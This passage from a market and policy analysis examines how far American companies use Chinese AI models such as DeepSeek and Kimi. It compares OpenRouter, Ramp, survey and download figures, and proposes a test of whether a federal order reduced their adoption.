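If a customer leaves DeepSeek's own API, DeepSeek loses the whole payment, but if Lindy leaves, only Atlas Cloud loses revenue. DeepSeek may still lose indirect benefits, such as bug reports, publicity, or the work of outside engineers who make its models run faster. These are valuable to a company that gives its models away, but they are hard to price.

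Other Chinese developers can set different terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, released in 2025, required very large commercial products to display the model's name but didn't charge a fee. A developer could ask big hosts for a share of their revenue, through a later licence or a separate contract, and would then lose more revenue if American use fell.

American inference providers would lose revenue if their customers stopped using Chinese models, but they can sell the replacements. InferenceNet and Morph, which both offer V4.1 Flash, were selling Ergo two days after Amazon released it. A customer who gives up DeepSeek may therefore not have to change suppliers.

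## How much US companies use Chinese models, before and after the order

Published figures for American companies' use of Chinese models ranged from 0.3% to 89% in 2026, mostly because the publishers counted different things. The order could lower one measure of adoption without changing another.

### Four ways to count adoption

Adoption of Chinese models can mean the share of tokens they process, the share of AI spending that goes to them, how often people download their weights, or the share of companies that pay for one.

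Suppose nine companies each send an American model a billion tokens a month, at $0.70 per million tokens. A tenth company runs AI agents day and night and sends 20 billion tokens a month to a Chinese model, at $0.13 per million. Chinese models then account for 10% of the companies, 69% of the tokens and 29% of the spending. If the tenth company pays an inference provider to run the model, it doesn't download the model itself.

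Each measure can mislead in its own way:

- Token counts give enormous weight to agents, which reread their own work many times. By November, agents sent 79% of the tokens on the router OpenRouter, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). A few heavy users can therefore move the total.
- A count of paying companies treats one that bought $5 of tokens for a test the same as one that runs its whole product on the model. It also misses companies that run free weights on their own servers.
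- Spending makes cheap models look unpopular. If DeepSeek halved its prices, spending on it could halve without a single customer leaving.
- A large inference provider can download a model once and serve thousands of companies, while a programmer's automated tests may download the same file every night.

### OpenRouter's customers before the notice

The highest token shares come from OpenRouter. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of American companies' tokens on the platform in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures that appear in Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*. From February 8, 2026, the share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%.

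Reports from later in July gave even higher numbers. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60% and another estimate of 63% for the first week of July. Fortune (2026) called 58% in mid-July a record, which conflicts with the 63% estimate unless the 58% is an average over several weeks. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, gives both numbers without explaining the difference. It also reports that DeepSeek had become American companies' most popular choice on the platform. Li reports that DeepSeek's share across all of OpenRouter rose from about 9% in January to 18% in June.

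OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of American companies. A company that only wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic or a cloud provider, so routers attract developers who compare prices and are willing to switch models. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate how much American companies use Chinese models.

But OpenRouter also misses a lot of the use of Chinese models, because it can't count tokens that a company processes on its own servers or buys directly from an inference provider. Coinbase, for example, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers through an internal gateway and cut its AI spending by almost half, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). None of that use appears in OpenRouter's figures unless Coinbase's gateway passes requests on to OpenRouter.

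### Ramp's customers before the notice

The spending-management company Ramp (2026) tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. In September, 0.3% of them paid DeepSeek, up from 0.2% in August, while 43.8% paid Anthropic.

DeepSeek had reached 0.3% once before, in January 2025, before falling back to 0.1%. In June 2026 it ranked first on Ramp's list of trending software vendors. In *Top SaaS Vendors on Ramp (June 2026)*, Kharazian (2026) wrote that he hadn't expected American firms to use DeepSeek, and stressed that they were paying the company directly and sending it data. He doubted that the trend would last, because businesses had competitive and security reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own service. A vendor can top the trending list with very few customers, because 0.3% of 85,000 companies is about 255.

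Counts of direct payments leave out companies that get Chinese models through another company, so Ramp also counts customers of model-serving platforms, which offer many open models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that spend money on AI used these platforms in June, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports 6.1% for July, and Ramp's next update, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), reports 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. The platforms also sell closed models, so Ramp thinks actual use of open models is probably lower. But this measure leaves out companies that host the weights themselves, and may miss those whose DeepSeek use is part of a larger cloud bill.

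In June the median company on these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median business that pays for AI. Of these companies, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most had added open models without replacing American ones. A company that already has an account with an American developer can more easily drop DeepSeek in response to the order.

### Large companies and downloads

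Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm and major investor in Anthropic, surveyed 400 American decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending. Chinese models received 89% of the respondents' spending on open models, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Kimi received 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% and Qwen 3%, while Meta's Llama received 7%.

Large companies spend only a small part of their AI budgets on Chinese models. Open models received only 4% of companies' spending on models, according to Ifeng. Chinese models' share of the total was therefore about 3.6%, and DeepSeek's was about 0.6%.

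Guancha also reports that open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year, apparently measured by use. That 19% of use can be only 4% of spending because open models are cheaper. The survey report gives an average price per million tokens of $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Out of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million that go to open models cost $2.47 and the other 81 million cost $56.70. Open models make up 4.2% of the total, almost exactly the share Ifeng reports. DeepSeek's tokens are much cheaper than Kimi's, so DeepSeek's share of use was probably larger than its share of spending.

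On Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, Chinese models recently accounted for 41.4% of downloads of generative models, about five percentage points more than American ones. Claude and OpenAI's closed models aren't available there, so the comparison leaves out the models on which American companies spend most of their money. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to learn in detail how people deploy Chinese models, which download counts don't show.

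| Measure | Users | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of open-model spending | Large US companies in Menlo's survey | September 2026 | 89% |
| Chinese share of tokens | US companies on OpenRouter | Mid-July 2026 | About 58% |
| Chinese share of generative-model downloads | Developers on Hugging Face | By September 2026 | 41.4% |
| Chinese open models' share of all model spending | Large US companies in Menlo's survey | September 2026 | About 3.6% |
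| Share of companies paying DeepSeek directly | US businesses on Ramp | September 2026 | 0.3% |

The lower figures are more useful than the 58% or the 89% for estimating how many American companies the order could affect. Chinese models made up a small share of American companies' spending, and relatively few companies bought them directly. But some of those companies used them very heavily.

### OpenRouter after October 19

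OpenRouter's weeks run from Monday to Sunday, so its weekly data can be split at the notice on Monday, October 19. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives figures from shortly before the notice, and *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) covers the first week after it. Liu (2026) covers the week ending November 22, and Liu's November 30 article covers the following week. The table shows only DeepSeek's most-used model in each week, in trillions of tokens.

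| Week | All models | DeepSeek's top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 5–11 | 172 | 41 | 24% |
| October 19–25 | 188 | 33.6 | 18% |
| November 2–8 | 210 | 53 | 25% |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 65 | 31% |
| November 23–29 | 252 | 100 | 40% |

The order probably didn't cause the fall to 18% in the first week after the notice. DeepSeek had just released V4.1-Flash-1017, and its customers were divided between that version and the older one, which ranked second that week. In the week of November 16–22, the older version still processed 15.4 trillion tokens. The two versions together had 38% of the platform's tokens, compared with 24% for V4.1 Flash in early October.

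DeepSeek's use on OpenRouter therefore grew very quickly after the notice. However, these figures cover customers worldwide, so they could rise even if American companies used DeepSeek less. Suppose American companies sent 12 of the 41 trillion tokens in early October and then halved their use to 6 trillion, while everyone else doubled theirs from 29 trillion to 58 trillion. The total would still rise to 64 trillion.

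If American companies were a large part of DeepSeek's business on the platform, the data make it unlikely that they left en masse. If they had sent half of DeepSeek's tokens and all of them had left, other customers would have had to nearly quadruple their use in six weeks. But a moderate fall in use among American companies, especially those with federal contracts, could easily go unnoticed in the worldwide total.

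Press reports often compare Chinese and American totals as well, but these comparisons can be misleading. Yicai Global's comparison includes only the platform's nine most-used models, and Liu's November 30 article includes only the top ten. When a Chinese model enters the list, the Chinese total can jump by that model's entire volume, even if use of the model grew only slightly. Following DeepSeek's models from week to week avoids this problem.

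Growth in tokens also doesn't mean that DeepSeek was getting a large share of customers' spending. In the week of November 16–22, its new version processed 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter but received only 5.2% of customers' spending on writing code to implement features, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Ramp and surveys after October 19

Ramp's data are more relevant in one way, because its customers are American. Among businesses that use its tool for tracking token spending, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from 0.1% in the week ending September 25 to 0.2% in the week ending October 23. Total tokens grew by 37% between those weeks, so DeepSeek's volume grew by at least that much. But only five days of the later week came after the notice, and few purchasing departments act that quickly. Ramp also warns that businesses using the tool aren't representative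 of all its customers.

Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the share of businesses paying for any AI reached 56.8% in October. He discusses Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the text but gives no figure for DeepSeek. An October figure would be hard to interpret because 18 of the month's 31 days came before the notice. November is the first full month after the notice that could show a change.

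Even then, Ramp's rounded percentages may be too coarse to show a change. Anything from 0.25% to 0.35% appears as 0.3%, so if 255 businesses were paying DeepSeek, about 40 of them could leave without changing the published number. The figure could also fall because companies had moved to an American host but still used the model.

Menlo published its survey report on November 3, but the pollster asked the questions between September 8 and 26, more than three weeks before the public learned of the order. The 89% is therefore a useful baseline, but it can't show whether the order had any effect. There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable survey from after October 19.

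### Decisions by providers and software vendors

OpenRouter, an American company, kept offering DeepSeek's models after the notice, as its late-November figures show, but its decision alone isn't evidence of what the rest of the industry did.

For a wider check, someone could start with the 31 providers of V4.1 Flash that Artificial Analysis listed in October and count how many still have a DeepSeek model in their catalogues in January. The count should include newer DeepSeek versions, since providers often replace an old version with a better one. It should also separate services for government customers from services for everyone else, because only a removal from the latter would be a spillover.

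Much less evidence is available for software vendors. *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, names Snowflake and Vercel as American companies that had already built DeepSeek technology into their products. The newspaper published it the day after the notice, too early to know whether either company would keep the model.

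Vendors' public statements would probably be a poor guide to which models they use. A vendor has little reason to admit that it used DeepSeek before replacing it, or to alert its federal customers that it still uses it. Model lists, release notes and answers to security questionnaires would be better evidence, though the questionnaires are usually private.

Few American providers and vendors have said publicly whether they dropped DeepSeek because of the order, so the number that did could be close to zero or fairly large.

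### Why July 24 is the wrong starting date

In its editorial, the Global Times points out that the order had been in place for almost three months when it became public, and argues that the ban did nothing to slow Chinese AI in that time. DeepSeek did grow in August and September, but American companies couldn't react to an order they didn't know about, so this period is a poor test of its effect on them.

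A July 24 starting date would also make it hard to separate the order's effects from those of other news. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights three days later, and officials were openly discussing sanctions and trade blacklisting that week. If companies' use of Chinese models changed in August, those events would explain it much better than an unpublished order would.

October 19 is the right starting date for nearly every private company, but there may be a few exceptions among contractors. An agency that received the order in July could have asked a supplier to remove DeepSeek without explaining why. That supplier's use would have fallen before October, so a comparison that starts on October 19 would understate the order's effect. This is a reason to examine some contractors separately.

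### New models released around the same time

Comparing usage before and after the October 19 notice may not show the order's effect, because DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 two days earlier and it quickly became OpenRouter's most-used model. DeepSeek's total usage could rise even if the order deterred some companies, if the new version attracted others.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, four days after the notice. Its use on OpenRouter grew more than tenfold in the month to November 22, according to Liu. Some companies may have moved from DeepSeek to Kimi because Kimi was better at difficult work, and others because the order named only DeepSeek, but the two groups would look the same in usage data.

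Amazon's Ergo arrived on December 1, so it can't have affected the weekly figures in the table. It will make later data harder to interpret, because it gives companies an American open-weight alternative that they didn't have in October. If DeepSeek loses American customers in December, some will have left because of Ergo, some because of the order, and some because the order worried them and Ergo made it easier to switch.

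DeepSeek's new version processed 54% more tokens in the last full week of November than in the week before. Some of the increase may have come from a discount, since OpenRouter listed V4.1 Flash at a much lower price for two days of that week.

### A fair test

A fair test would follow the same American companies before and after October 19, and compare those with federal contracts to similar companies without them. Researchers could identify many contractors from USAspending.gov, the government's public database of awards. They would also need usage records from a router, a payments company or a large inference provider.

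The first comparison could use the six weeks from September 7 to October 18 and the six from October 19 to November 29, which end just before Ergo's release. For each company, the researchers would record whether it regularly used DeepSeek and whether it used Qwen or Kimi. Here is an invented set of results:

| Share of companies using the model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, contractors | 12% | 9% | −3 points |
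| DeepSeek, other companies | 12% | 14% | +2 points |
| Qwen or Kimi, contractors | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| Qwen or Kimi, other companies | 10% | 14% | +4 points |

Contractors' use of DeepSeek fell by 3 points while other companies' use rose by 2, a relative fall of 5 points. Contractors' use of Qwen or Kimi rose by 3 points, 1 point less than other companies' use. So contractors became slightly more cautious about Chinese models in general, and the other 4 points of the relative fall in DeepSeek use were specific to DeepSeek. The release of V4.1-Flash-1017 shouldn't distort this comparison much, as long as it appealed equally to both groups.

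The last subtraction exaggerates the effect if contractors replaced DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi, because each switch lowers one figure and raises the other. Researchers should publish all four changes and the final number, and check several earlier six-week periods. If contractors were already leaving DeepSeek faster than other companies in the summer, the order may have caused little of the difference in autumn.

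A more serious problem is that this comparison treats companies without federal contracts as unaffected by the order, but the experts' prediction is partly about those companies. If the order discouraged both groups equally, the comparison would show no effect.

Measuring whether the order also affected companies without federal contracts requires other comparisons. In the invented results, these companies' use of DeepSeek grew by 2 points and their use of Qwen or Kimi by 4. DeepSeek's slower growth could mean that the order deterred some companies, or just that Kimi K3.1 Pro was an attractive new product. Researchers could separate these explanations a little by looking at similar companies in Canada or Britain, which could use the same models but had less reason to care about American procurement rules. They could also compare American companies that sell to federal contractors with those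 that don't, since only the first group is likely to receive many questionnaires about DeepSeek.

The researchers should count companies instead of tokens, so that one firm with thousands of agents doesn't determine the result. They should record which model a company uses, regardless of who hosts it. They should also report new users separately from existing ones, because the experts' prediction was about adoption.

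Ramp's published data covers too few DeepSeek customers for a test like this. If a tenth of the roughly 255 businesses that pay DeepSeek had federal contracts, that would be only about 25 businesses, and two or three leaving for unrelated reasons would noticeably change the result. OpenRouter and the large inference providers have far more customers using Chinese models, so they are better able to run the test, but they may not want to publish results that worry their customers.

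A result of zero in November 2026 would show only that companies didn't react quickly, so the researchers would also need to repeat the comparison in mid-2027, when more companies will have reviewed their suppliers or renewed annual contracts.
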